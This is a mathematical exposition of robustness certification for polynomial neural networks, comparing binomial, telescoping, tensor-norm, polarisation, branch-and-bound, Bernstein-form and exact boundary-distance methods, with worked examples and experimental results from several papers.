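When a polynomial has terms of several degrees, the bound can overshoot at every input because it adds norms, ignoring any cancellation between degrees. For x³ − x, whose coefficients have opposite signs, the bound at |x| = 1 and ε = 0.1 is 0.331 + 0.1 = 0.431, while the largest possible change is 0.331 − 0.1 = 0.231. The gap is much larger for the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10, which has coefficients of alternating sign as large as 1,280 in absolute value. Its value stays between −1 and 1 for every x between −1 and 1, so it can't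 change by more than 2 when |x| = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, but the binomial bound is about 1,734.

Cancellation survives if the terms of the same order are added across all degrees before taking norms. This amounts to rewriting f as a polynomial in δ, centred on the particular input x. For x³ − x at x = 1, the change is

(1 + δ)³ − (1 + δ) = 2δ + 3δ² + δ³

and the sum of absolute values at δ = 0.1 is 0.2 + 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.231, which is exact here. By the triangle inequality, the recentred bound is never larger than the binomial bound. The price is that the new coefficients depend on x, so someone who wants to certify a thousand images has to calculate them a thousand times.

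*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) recentres on regions instead of single inputs, so each recentring covers many inputs. It does this to certify Lipschitz constants for polynomials that arise in proofs about dynamical systems. The method divides the input space into small boxes, recentres the polynomial on each box, adds up the largest absolute value each recentred monomial can take in that box, and keeps the largest total over all the boxes. For x³ − x on the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, recentring bounds the polynomial's absolute value by 0.231, while adding up the two original monomials gives a looser bound of 1.331 + 1.1 = 2.431.

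### The telescoping bound

A different route starts from a school identity for two numbers u and v:

uᵏ − vᵏ = (u − v)(uᵏ⁻¹ + uᵏ⁻²v + … + vᵏ⁻¹)

The second bracket has k terms. If |u| and |v| are at most R, each term is at most Rᵏ⁻¹ in size, so |uᵏ − vᵏ| ≤ kRᵏ⁻¹|u − v|.

For tensors, the same idea is to change x into y = x + δ one place at a time. In degree 3,

T₃(y, y, y) − T₃(x, x, x) = T₃(δ, y, y) + T₃(x, δ, y) + T₃(x, x, δ)

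Each term on the right is the difference between two neighbouring steps, and the intermediate steps cancel like the sections of a folding telescope. In degree k there are k terms, each with a single δ. If x and x + δ both lie in a ball of radius R, the telescoping bound follows:

‖T_k(x + δ, …, x + δ) − T_k(x, …, x)‖ ≤ k‖T_k‖Rᵏ⁻¹ε

Bubeck and colleagues prove the bound k‖T_k‖Rᵏ⁻¹ε for vectors of length 1, where it becomes k‖T_k‖ε. Because the bound is proportional to ε, k‖T_k‖Rᵏ⁻¹ is also an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius R. For x² on the real line, this upper bound is 2R, which is the exact constant.

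Which bound is smaller depends on what is known about x + δ. If x has norm r and nothing else limits x + δ, then R has to be r + ε. The telescoping bound then counts every copy of x as having norm r + ε, when it only has norm r. Using the correct norm for each copy changes the sum to

‖T_k‖ε((r + ε)ᵏ⁻¹ + r(r + ε)ᵏ⁻² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = ‖T_k‖((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ)

which is the binomial bound again. So in this situation the binomial bound is always smaller for degrees of 2 or more.

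Suppose instead that x + δ cannot leave the ball of radius r. This happens when r = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, or when a program rescales every input, including perturbed ones, to length 1. Then R = r, and the telescoping bound is k‖T_k‖rᵏ⁻¹ε, which is only the order-1 part of the binomial bound and so is smaller. For degree 10 with ‖T_k‖ = 1, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the telescoping bound is 1.0 and the binomial bound is 1.594.

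The telescoping bound loses its advantage for inputs well inside the ball. For an input of norm 0.5 in a ball of radius 1, with k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the telescoping bound is still 0.4, but the binomial bound is 0.6⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.067. We can also use the norm of x and the radius of the ball together. If x has norm r and x + δ has norm at most R, with R larger than r, the sum above becomes ‖T_k‖ε(Rᵏ − rᵏ)/(R − r). For r = 0.95, R = 1, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.371, compared with 0.401 for the binomial bound and 0.4 for the telescoping bound.

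Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, apply the telescoping argument to the classical model they compare with their quantum one. For an input x and M training examples x₁, …, x_M, the model sums the terms aᵢ(xᵢ·x)ⁿ. All the vectors have length 1, so R = 1, and each term changes by at most n|aᵢ| times the length of the perturbation. They conclude that the perturbation size they can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the degree n grows. This conclusion requires the perturbed input to have length 1 too. Otherwise, R = 1 + ε and the bound on the change has an extra factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with the degree.

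### Estimates of the binomial coefficients

Proofs often replace C(k,j) by something simpler. Writing the coefficient as k(k−1)⋯(k−j+1)/j! and raising every factor in the numerator to k shows that C(k,j) ≤ kʲ/j!. The sum over orders is then part of the series for the exponential function, so

(r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ ≤ rᵏ(e^(kε/r) − 1)

For k = 10, the estimate is exact at j = 1 and gives 50 instead of 45 at j = 2. By j = 5 it gives 833 instead of 252, and at j = 10 it gives 2,756 instead of 1. These large errors add little to the bound when ε/r is small, because the coefficient of order j is multiplied by (ε/r)ʲ.

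Larger perturbations remove this protection. The exponential estimate depends only on the product kε/r, so with r = 1 it is about 22,025 both for k = 100 with ε = 0.1 and for k = 10 with ε = 1. The binomial bound is about 13,780 for the smaller perturbation and 1,023 for the larger one.

A much cruder estimate applies when r = 1 and ε ≤ 1. Since εʲ ≤ ε for every order j ≥ 1, and the binomial coefficients from j = 1 to k add up to 2ᵏ − 1,

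(1 + ε)ᵏ − 1 ≤ (2ᵏ − 1)ε

This crude bound is proportional to ε and easy to handle, but it scales every order by ε, as if each were order 1. In degree 10 with ε = 0.1, order 5 contributes 252 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00252 to the binomial bound and 252 × 0.1 = 25.2 to the crude one. On a graph of (1 + ε)ᵏ − 1 against ε, the crude bound is the straight line joining the points at ε = 0 and ε = 1, and the first-order term kε is the tangent at 0. In degree 10, the crude bound has slope 1,023 and the tangent has slope 10.

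The table compares the estimates for r = 1, ε = 0.1 and ‖T_k‖ = 1.

| | Formula for r = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order term (not a bound) | kε | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Binomial bound | (1 + ε)ᵏ − 1 | 0.21 | 0.464 | 1.594 |
| Exponential estimate | e^(kε) − 1 | 0.221 | 0.492 | 1.718 |
| Telescoping bound, R = 1.1 | kRᵏ⁻¹ε | 0.22 | 0.532 | 2.358 |
| Crude estimate | (2ᵏ − 1)ε | 0.3 | 1.5 | 102.3 |

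For these values, the exponential estimate is 5% to 8% larger than the binomial bound. The crude estimate is 64 times the binomial bound in degree 10, so a perturbation limit derived from it would be far smaller than necessary.

The first-order term is the smallest number in every column, but the polynomial's change can exceed it. As x goes from 1 to 1.1, x⁴ increases by 0.4641, while the first-order term is 0.4. By the telescoping argument, the first-order term is a valid bound only when x + δ stays in the ball of radius r. Otherwise, the bound must also cover the higher-order terms. For a tensor of norm 1, these add at most C(k,2)(r + ε)ᵏ⁻²ε² by Taylor's theorem, which raises the totals to 0.473 in degree 4 and 1.965 in degree 10.

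### Computing the norm of a tensor

All these bounds contain ‖T_k‖, which is much harder to compute than a matrix norm when k ≥ 3. For a single score, T₂ is a symmetric matrix, and its norm in Euclidean space is the spectral norm. T₃ is an array with three indices. Hillar and Lim (2009) prove in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* that both computing and approximating the spectral norm of such an array are NP-hard, and that computing it remains NP-hard when the array is symmetric.

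This obstacle arises in degree 2 for a network with several outputs, because its array needs one index for the output and two for the inputs. Measuring the outputs in ℓ∞ avoids it in this one case, because the norm is then the largest of several matrix norms, one for each output.

The hardness results do not rule out looser upper bounds. Searching for the unit vectors that give the largest output yields only a lower bound on the norm, as power iteration does. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound for Euclidean length, as it is for matrices, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Bubeck and colleagues repeat a proof that, for d inputs and a single output, the Frobenius norm is at most d^((k−1)/2) times the true norm. For a 784-pixel image and degree 3, it overestimates the true norm by at most a factor of 784.

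Flattening the array into a matrix gives a better bound. For example, the first index can label the rows and all combinations of the remaining indices can label the columns. The spectral norm of this matrix is at least ‖T_k‖, because it is a maximum over all unit vectors with dᵏ⁻¹ entries, whereas ‖T_k‖ is a maximum over only those that are products of k − 1 vectors. The spectral norm is also never larger than the Frobenius norm.

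The polynomial x₁x₂x₃ shows the difference. Its symmetric tensor has six nonzero entries, one for each ordering of the three variables, and each entry equals 1/6.

- The true norm is 1/(3√3), or 0.192, which the polynomial reaches when the three variables are equal.
- Flattening gives a 3 × 9 matrix whose rows have length √2/6 and no nonzero columns in common, so its spectral norm is 0.236.
- The Frobenius norm is 1/√6, or 0.408.

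*Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (2022) relates the gap between the true norm ‖T‖ and the Frobenius norm to how well a rank-one tensor can approximate T. The closest rank-one tensor leaves a squared error equal to the squared Frobenius norm of T minus ‖T‖². For x₁x₂x₃, that tensor accounts for only 22% of the squared Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm equals the true norm when T has rank one and overestimates it more as the weights spread over many directions.

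The telescoping bound can, in principle, also give an upper bound on the norm ‖T_k‖. Bubeck and colleagues choose a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within 1/(2k) of one of them. Let m be the largest absolute value of the polynomial on this set. By Banach's theorem, the polynomial's absolute value reaches ‖T_k‖ at some unit vector. By the telescoping bound, the polynomial's value there differs from its value at the nearest point of the set by at most k‖T_k‖/(2k) = ‖T_k‖/2. Therefore ‖T_k‖ ≤ m + ‖T_k‖/2, which gives ‖T_k‖ ≤ 2m. This argument is useful in proofs but not for images, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

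Even storing the tensor soon becomes impractical. For 784 pixels and one score, T₃ has 482 million entries and T₄ has 378 billion. Symmetry reduces the number of distinct entries in Tₖ only by a factor of about k!, which is 24 for T₄. Practical polynomial networks therefore store their weights as products of smaller matrices, and bounds for these networks use the norms of those matrices.

### Polarisation

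It would be easier to maximize |T_k(x, …, x)| over a single unit vector x than to search over k different vectors. The maximum, M_k, is never larger than ‖T_k‖, but it may be smaller, and then it cannot replace ‖T_k‖ in the bounds.

For example, take x₁² − x₂² and measure inputs in ℓ∞. Both squares are at most 1 when the input has norm 1, so M₂ = 1. The tensor T₂(u, v) = u₁v₁ − u₂v₂ has norm 2, attained at u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the binomial bound is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the polynomial from 0 to 0.4, which is within this bound but exceeds the 0.21 obtained by using M₂ in place of the norm.

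The polarisation formula recovers the values of the tensor from those of the polynomial, and so shows how large the gap can be. For a single output in degree 2,

T₂(u, v) = (T₂(u + v, u + v) − T₂(u − v, u − v))/4

In degree k, the formula adds the polynomial's values at all 2ᵏ combinations ±u₁ ± u₂ … ± u_k, with appropriate signs, and divides by 2ᵏk!. Each combination has norm at most k, so the polynomial is at most kᵏM_k there. This gives

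‖T_k‖ ≤ (kᵏ/k!) M_k

The factor kᵏ/k! is the polarisation constant. It is 2 in degree 2, 4.5 in degree 3, 10.7 in degree 4 and about 2,756 in degree 10. Dimant, Galicer and Rodríguez (2019) explain in *The polarization constant of finite dimensional complex spaces is one* that no smaller constant works for every norm. The product x₁x₂⋯x_k reaches this constant when inputs are measured in ℓ1. The product is largest when each variable is 1/k, so M_k = 1/kᵏ. The tensor equals 1/k! when its k inputs are unit vectors along the k different axes, which is kᵏ/k! times M_k.

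In Euclidean space there is no gap, because by Banach's theorem a symmetric tensor reaches its norm with the same unit vector in every argument. Without symmetry, no constant multiple of the polynomial's norm could bound the tensor's norm. For example, the function u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ has norm 1 but gives the zero polynomial.

Dimant and colleagues also studied how fast the gap can grow with the degree when the number of inputs is fixed. They take the k-th root of the smallest constant that works for a given norm and let k go to infinity. The general constant kᵏ/k! gives e, or about 2.72. For a fixed number of inputs, they prove that the limit is at most 2 if the inputs are real and exactly 1 if they are complex. For two real inputs with the ℓ1 norm, it lies between 1.19 and 1.41. These limits are little help for image classifiers, because they apply when the degree is large compared with the number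 of inputs, and an image usually has far more pixels than the degree of the network. There are then enough inputs to form a product of k different variables, which reaches the full gap of kᵏ/k! under the ℓ1 norm.

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove a similar comparison for inputs with bounded ℓ∞ norm and bounded dot products with a network's weight vectors. For any fixed degree, the gap is at most a constant factor. They then use the expansion by order to show that a model is not robust.

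Their model is the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, which keeps the hidden features fixed at their random starting values and trains only a linear combination of them. After smoothing with a little random noise, it becomes a sum of tensor terms like the ones above. The proof exchanges the usual roles: it starts from a perturbation y and treats the clean input z as the change, so that

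|T_r(y + z, …, y + z) − T_r(y, …, y)| ≤ Σ C(r,j) |T_r(z, …, z, y, …, y)|

where r is now the degree and j counts the copies of z. Allen-Zhu and Li do not replace the terms on the right by norms. They take about √d inputs that have no nonzero entries in common, for d input dimensions, and use random signs to bound the sum of these changes over all the inputs together. Most inputs must then have a small effect compared with a well-chosen perturbation, which decides the sign of the output almost alone. In their data, z and −z always have opposite labels. The same perturbation gives both the same label, so the model gets at least one of them wrong, and its error rate under attack is close to 50% or higher.

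## Bounds for polynomial networks with factorised weights

Polynomial networks with factorised weights multiply the outputs of several ordinary matrices, so the number of weights grows linearly with the polynomial's degree instead of exponentially. Zhu and colleagues derived Lipschitz bounds for two such designs, CCP and NCP, using only the norms of those matrices.

### The CCP model

CCP stands for coupled CP decomposition, after a standard way of writing a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms. The network computes

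f(x) = C(U₁x ∘ U₂x ∘ … ∘ U_kx)

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each matrix U_i has one row per hidden unit, so every hidden unit multiplies k weighted sums of the input, and C combines the hidden units into scores. With 784 pixels, ten classes, degree 5 and 30 hidden units, the network has about 118,000 weights. The full degree-5 tensor for a single score would have almost 300 trillion entries.

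Every term in this formula has degree k. To include lower-degree terms, Zhu and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input, so that each weighted sum can contain a bias.

Their theorem measures inputs and outputs in ℓ∞ and requires every entry of the input to lie between −1 and 1. On this unit ball,

Lip∞(f) ≤ k ‖C‖∞ ‖U₁‖∞ ‖U₂‖∞ ⋯ ‖U_k‖∞

where Lip∞ is the local Lipschitz constant and ‖U_i‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute weights. The telescoping argument proves it. Replacing x by x + δ in one factor at a time leaves k terms, each containing a single U_iδ. No entry of U_iδ exceeds ‖U_i‖∞ε in size and, because both inputs lie in the ball, no entry of another factor exceeds the norm of its matrix. Each term is therefore at most ε times the product of the norms, and C multiplies their sum by at most ‖C‖∞. Zhu and colleagues reach the same result by bounding the Jacobian, which also has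 k terms, one for each factor.

The bound is exact for (w·x)ᵏ, where all the factors are equal and so reach their largest values at the same input. It is too large when the factors cannot all reach their largest values at the same input. For example, x₁² − x₂² factorises into (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Both factors have norm 2, but when one is at its maximum of 2, the other is zero. The theorem gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while the true constant is 4.

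The theorem's bound can also be loose because it multiplies the largest row sums of the matrices, even if these rows belong to different hidden units, whose outputs the network never multiplies together. Suppose that one hidden unit computes (3x₁)(x₂), another computes (x₁)(3x₂), and C adds them to give 6x₁x₂. Both U₁ and U₂ have norm 3 and C has norm 2, so the theorem gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36. An easy fix is to multiply the row sums within each hidden unit first. This gives 3 for both units and a bound of 2 × (3 + 3) = 12, which is the true constant.

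Zhu and colleagues use a similar row-by-row norm in their analysis of overfitting. For training, they replace it with the product of matrix norms because constraining the row-by-row norm is a difficult non-convex problem. In their degree-4 networks, the two quantities grew at the same rate during training and their ratio stayed close to 1. Someone who only wants to certify a trained network can use the tighter row-by-row norm with almost no extra computation.

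### Leaving the unit ball

The proof uses the unit ball to bound every factor that does not contain δ. For x¹⁰ and a perturbation of 0.1, the theorem gives a bound of 1.0. But moving from 1 to 1.1 leaves the ball and changes the output by 1.594, which equals the full binomial bound.

For images, a certificate based on the theorem covers only perturbed images whose pixels stay in the legal range. The attack that Zhu and colleagues use during training keeps each pixel within ε of its original value but, as written, does not clip it to that range. To cover such perturbations, we can use the product of norms in the binomial bound:

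‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖∞ ≤ ‖C‖∞ ‖U₁‖∞ ⋯ ‖U_k‖∞ ((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ)

This works because the product is an upper bound on the norm of the network's coefficient tensor. If the input includes the constant 1, r is at least 1 even for a very dark image.

The appended 1 also causes a problem in the Euclidean norm. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for every p-norm, again on the unit ball. Appending a 1 keeps an input inside the ℓ∞ unit ball but moves every nonzero input outside the ℓ2 unit ball. An image of length 1 becomes a vector of length √2, so the bound needs an extra factor of (√2)ᵏ⁻¹, or about 22.6 for degree k = 10.

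### The NCP model

In the nested version, NCP, the hidden units mix between multiplications:

y₁ = A₁x ∘ s₁

yₙ = Aₙx ∘ Sₙyₙ₋₁, for n = 2, …, k

f(x) = Cy_k

Here s₁ is a vector of weights, and each matrix Sₙ combines the previous hidden units before the next multiplication by a weighted sum of the input. On the ℓ∞ unit ball, Zhu and colleagues prove that

Lip∞(f) ≤ k ‖C‖∞ (‖A₁‖∞ ‖S₁‖∞) ⋯ (‖A_k‖∞ ‖S_k‖∞)

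where ‖S₁‖∞ means the largest absolute entry of s₁.

The factor k appears for the same reason as before. Let Pₙ be the product of the norms up to step n, which is also an upper bound on the entries of yₙ. If a perturbation of size ε moves yₙ₋₁ by at most Δ, then it moves yₙ by at most

‖Aₙ‖∞ ‖Sₙ‖∞ (Pₙ₋₁ε + Δ)

The first term comes from the change in Aₙx and the second from the change in yₙ₋₁. The bound starts at P₁ε and gains one more copy of Pₙε at each step, so the final bound is kP_kε. Because the matrices Sₙ act one after another, this bound can overestimate the change in the output in the same way as the product bound for layered networks.

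### Training with a limit on the norms

Zhu and colleagues used their theorem to design a training method, which they tested in 2022. After every ten steps of ordinary training, the method finds each row of each weight matrix whose absolute weights add up to more than a chosen limit, and replaces it with the nearest row that meets the limit. This controls ‖U_i‖∞ exactly, because that norm is the largest of the row sums. The replacement, called projection onto an ℓ1 ball, moves all the weights in the row towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero. With a limit of 1, for example, the row (0.8, 0.5, −0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0).

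The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The researchers trained for 100 passes through the data and applied projection only in the second half. They then attacked the test images in two ways. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every pixel by ε in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, 20 in these experiments, and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. The table gives the accuracy of a degree-4 CCP network.

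| Attack | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Single step, ε = 0.1 | 12.9% | 46.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 5.6% | 49.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.2% | 29.0% |

Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, left accuracy under PGD at 5.0% for ε = 0.1. A penalty on the Jacobian raised it to 12.2%. For a degree-10 network, projection raised it from 1.9% to 47.9%.

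These accuracies were measured under attack and are not certified robust accuracies. PGD's twenty steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one step of the same total size, yet the projected network was more accurate against PGD than against the single step. PGD must have missed adversarial examples that the single step found, so the network's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is at most 46.4%.

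A single network may not achieve both the unchanged clean accuracy of 87.3% and the 49.6% accuracy under attack. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit on the row sums, accuracy under attack was best with a limit near 1, but clean accuracy was best near 2.7 and fell when the limit was very tight.

The method helped less on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A convolutional degree-4 network scored 65.1% on clean images without projection and 65.2% with it. Projection raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 15.1% under the single-step attack at ε = 0.1, and from 0.4% to 11.7% under PGD at ε = 0.3. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always returns the same class scores 10% under any attack.

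Projection also added little to adversarial training when perturbations were small. For a degree-10 network trained on adversarial images of handwritten letters, it raised accuracy under PGD only from 68.4% to 68.5% at ε = 0.1, but from 35.6% to 42.2% at ε = 0.3.

### Branch and bound

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, developed an algorithm called VPN that can both find adversarial examples and prove that none exist. It works directly with the quantity that decides the prediction,

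g(x) = (score of the correct class) − (score of a rival class)

and looks for its minimum over the box of allowed images, in which each pixel xᵢ lies between limits lᵢ and uᵢ. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no perturbation in the box changes the answer.

PGD gives an upper bound on the minimum, because any image it finds has a value of g at least that high. For a lower bound, VPN replaces g by

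g_α(x) = g(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ)

Inside the box every product in the sum is zero or negative, so g_α is never above g. The added term curves upwards and, if α is large enough, makes g_α convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent can find its lowest value. For example, if g is t − t² on the interval from 0 to 1 and α = 1, the added term is t² − t and g_α is zero everywhere. The lower bound is therefore 0, which is the true minimum of g.

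A positive lower bound proves that the box contains no adversarial example for this rival class. If PGD reaches a value of zero or less, it has found one. If neither happens, VPN halves the box across its widest side and repeats the procedure on both halves. This strategy, called branch and bound, finds the minimum to any chosen accuracy if it has enough time.

Unlike a norm bound, this method keeps the slope of g at every point, including all cancellation between weights. It loses precision only through the curvature term. For n pixels, each free to move by ε in either direction, g_α lies below g by at most αnε². With 784 pixels and α = 1, the largest gap is 0.18 for ε = 0.015 and 71 for ε = 0.3. Splitting narrows this gap slowly because halving the range of one pixel removes less than 0.1% of it. The method is therefore likely to run out of time on images where the first lower bound falls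 far short.

The choice of α depends on the Hessian of g, the matrix of its second derivatives. VPN uses interval arithmetic to find the smallest and largest value of each entry over the box. From these values it builds a single matrix whose lowest eigenvalue is no higher than that of any Hessian in the box. It then sets α to half the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix. For colour images of 96 × 96 pixels, the matrix would have 764 million entries, but the factorised weights let VPN multiply it by a vector without storing it.

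VPN estimates this eigenvalue by power iteration, which approaches it from below, so stopping early can make α too small for g_α to be convex. Stopping gradient descent early also leaves a value above the minimum of g_α. Both errors make VPN more likely to certify an input, so a strict proof would need to bound them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that can solve the problem exactly when the degree is 2. For networks with 16 hidden units, the two methods gave the same counts of robust and non-robust images whenever VPN finished every image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, both proved 277 of 460 correctly classified images robust and found adversarial examples for the other 183. VPN took about 1 second per image and Gurobi about 250. Gurobi ran out of memory on the 96 × 96 images of the STL10 dataset.

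The next table shows results for convolutional networks. The ceiling is the highest certified robust accuracy possible given the adversarial examples that VPN found. DeepT-Fast is an existing verification method that, unlike plain interval arithmetic, tracks some relations between quantities.

| Data and degree | ε | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Ceiling | VPN time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4 | 0.015 | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 50 s |
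| MNIST digits, 4 | 0.026 | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 69 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1/255 | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 275 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 224 s |
| STL10, 4 | 1/255 | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 2,481 s |

Interval arithmetic alone certified no images in any of these cases, although it took less than four seconds per image. The comparison does not include the norm bound of Zhu and colleagues.

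At higher degrees, certified accuracy is often much further below the ceiling. A fully connected degree-5 network with 81 hidden units and 318,000 weights reached a certified robust accuracy of 88.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.015, with a ceiling of 91.1%. But a degree-5 network with 30 hidden units, tested at a larger ε, reached only 24.7%, with a ceiling of 81.1%. For a degree-8 network with 70 hidden units, VPN certified only 0.6% of images, although the ceiling was 91.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the failure to interval arithmetic, whose errors accumulate with each multiplication and make α much too large.

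VPN also came closer to the ceiling when the images were smaller. For degree-4 networks with 25 hidden units, trained on STL10 images at ε = 1/255, it certified 4.8% of images at full size, with a ceiling of 10.6%. After the researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and retrained the networks, it certified 17.9%, with a ceiling of 18.0%.

### Bernstein form

Interval arithmetic is loose because it treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For example, to bound t² − t for t between 0 and 1, it subtracts the interval [0, 1] for t from the interval [0, 1] for t². This gives [−1, 1], but the true range is [−0.25, 0].

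A change of basis gives a tighter answer. The Bernstein polynomials of degree n are

B_i(t) = C(n,i) tⁱ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0, …, n

The polynomials B₀(t), …, Bₙ(t) are nonnegative on the interval from 0 to 1, and by the binomial theorem they always add up to (t + 1 − t)ⁿ = 1. Every polynomial of degree at most n is a combination b₀B₀(t) + … + bₙBₙ(t), so its value at each t in this interval is a weighted average of the coefficients bᵢ and lies between the smallest and largest of them.

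In degree 2, the three basis polynomials are (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². Since t² − t = −0.5 · 2t(1 − t), the Bernstein coefficients are 0, −0.5 and 0, and the enclosure is [−0.5, 0]. The first and last coefficients always equal the polynomial's values at the two ends of the interval.

Splitting the interval tightens the enclosure. On the left half, from 0 to 0.5, the coefficients become 0, −0.25 and −0.25, and on the right half they are −0.25, −0.25 and 0. Together they give the exact range. Writing the polynomial in a higher-degree basis also tightens the enclosure, but more slowly.

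| Method for t² − t on [0, 1] | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| Binomial bound around t = 0.5 | [−1.5, 1] |
| Interval arithmetic on t² − t | [−1, 1] |
| Interval arithmetic on t(t − 1) | [−1, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 2 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 4 | [−0.333, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 2, after one split | [−0.25, 0] |

For several variables, the basis consists of all products of one-variable Bernstein polynomials, one for each variable. A polynomial with degree up to n in each of d variables has (n + 1)ᵈ coefficients. With n = 4, there are 25 coefficients for two variables and almost 10 million for ten. An image with 784 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients even with n = 1, so nobody can apply the method directly to a whole image classifier.

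Networks with Bernstein activations avoid this by using the one-variable form in each neuron. The neuron's weighted sum lies in a known interval [l, u], and its activation is a polynomial in Bernstein form on that interval, with trainable weights b₀, …, bₙ. The smallest and largest of these weights bound the neuron's output, and the next layer uses these bounds to compute its own intervals. Each neuron needs only n + 1 of these weights, so their total number grows with the number of neurons and not exponentially with the number of inputs. Stacking s such layers gives a polynomial of degree up to nˢ without expanding it.

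The coefficients also limit the slope. The derivative of a Bernstein polynomial has Bernstein coefficients n(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ)/(u − l), so the activation's Lipschitz constant on [l, u] is at most

n × max |bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ| / (u − l)

For t² − t this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exact. The product bound can therefore cover a network with these activations, as long as every neuron's input stays in its interval. Outside the interval some basis polynomials may be negative, and neither the enclosure nor the slope bound holds. If training changes the weights in one layer, the intervals in later layers need updating too.

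Bernstein activations tighten the bounds on each neuron's range, but they do not capture relations between neurons. If two neurons compute t² for the same t between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but subtracting their separate intervals [0, 1] gives the enclosure [−1, 1].

### The exact distance to the decision boundary

Each of these methods certifies a safe perturbation size, but usually not the largest safe size. For Euclidean perturbations, the largest is the distance from the input to the nearest point where another class ties with the predicted one. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute this distance by solving polynomial equations.

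As an example, a classifier with two inputs has scores 4 and x₁² + 4x₂². The classes tie on the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4. At the input (1, 0), the margin is 4 − 1 = 3. The binomial bound certifies every ε with 4((1 + ε)² − 1) < 3, or ε below 0.323. Recentring the polynomial on this input relaxes the condition to 2ε + 4ε² < 3, or ε below 0.651. The exact distance from the input to the ellipse is 0.816.

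To find it, note that the line from an input ξ to the nearest boundary point must meet the boundary at a right angle. If B(x) is the difference between two scores, this gives the equations

B(x) = 0

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0

where ∇B is the gradient of B and λ is an unknown number. For the ellipse, the solutions are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3, and two mirror-image points at (4/3, ±0.745), both at distance 0.816. The smallest distance is the answer.

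With more than two classes, Alexandr and colleagues solve these equations for each rival class separately and take the smallest distance. They prove that this minimum is exact, even though the equations for each rival ignore the other classes' scores. If a third class overtook the predicted class on the way to a tie, the path would already have crossed a nearer tie with that third class.

Ordinary optimisation might stop at the point (2, 0) and overestimate the distance. Alexandr and colleagues instead use homotopy continuation, which finds all the solutions. It starts with an easy system of equations with known solutions and gradually changes it into the target system, following each solution as it moves. To solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, for example, it can start from the three solutions of x³ = 1. One path ends at 2 and the others at the complex numbers 1 ± √3i. The method has to follow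 complex solutions because solutions can change from real to complex, or from complex to real, along the way, but only real endpoints count as possible inputs.

The number of complex solutions for a typical ξ is the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary. It is 4 for the ellipse above and 2 for a circle. Alexandr and colleagues use it as a measure of the cost of exact verification, since homotopy continuation must find every solution. For a network with one hidden layer, activation tᵏ and typical weights, they prove that it equals

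k(1 + (k − 1) + (k − 1)² + … + (k − 1)^(q−1))

where q is the number of inputs or the number of hidden units, whichever is smaller. A narrow hidden layer helps because any change to the input that leaves all the weighted sums unchanged has no effect on the scores. The nearest boundary point therefore differs from ξ only in the q directions that matter.

| q | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
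| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 3,069 | 118,096 |
| 30 | 60 | 3.2 billion | 412 trillion |

With quadratic activations, the number of solutions is only 2q, so exact verification may be possible even for fairly wide networks. The number grows exponentially with q for activations of degree 3 or higher. Most of the solutions are complex and don't affect robustness. For random networks of unlimited width with one input, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real solutions is k/√(2k − 1), or about 2.3 for k = 10, compared with 10 complex ones. The algorithm still has to follow all the solutions, real and complex, to be sure of finding the nearest real one.

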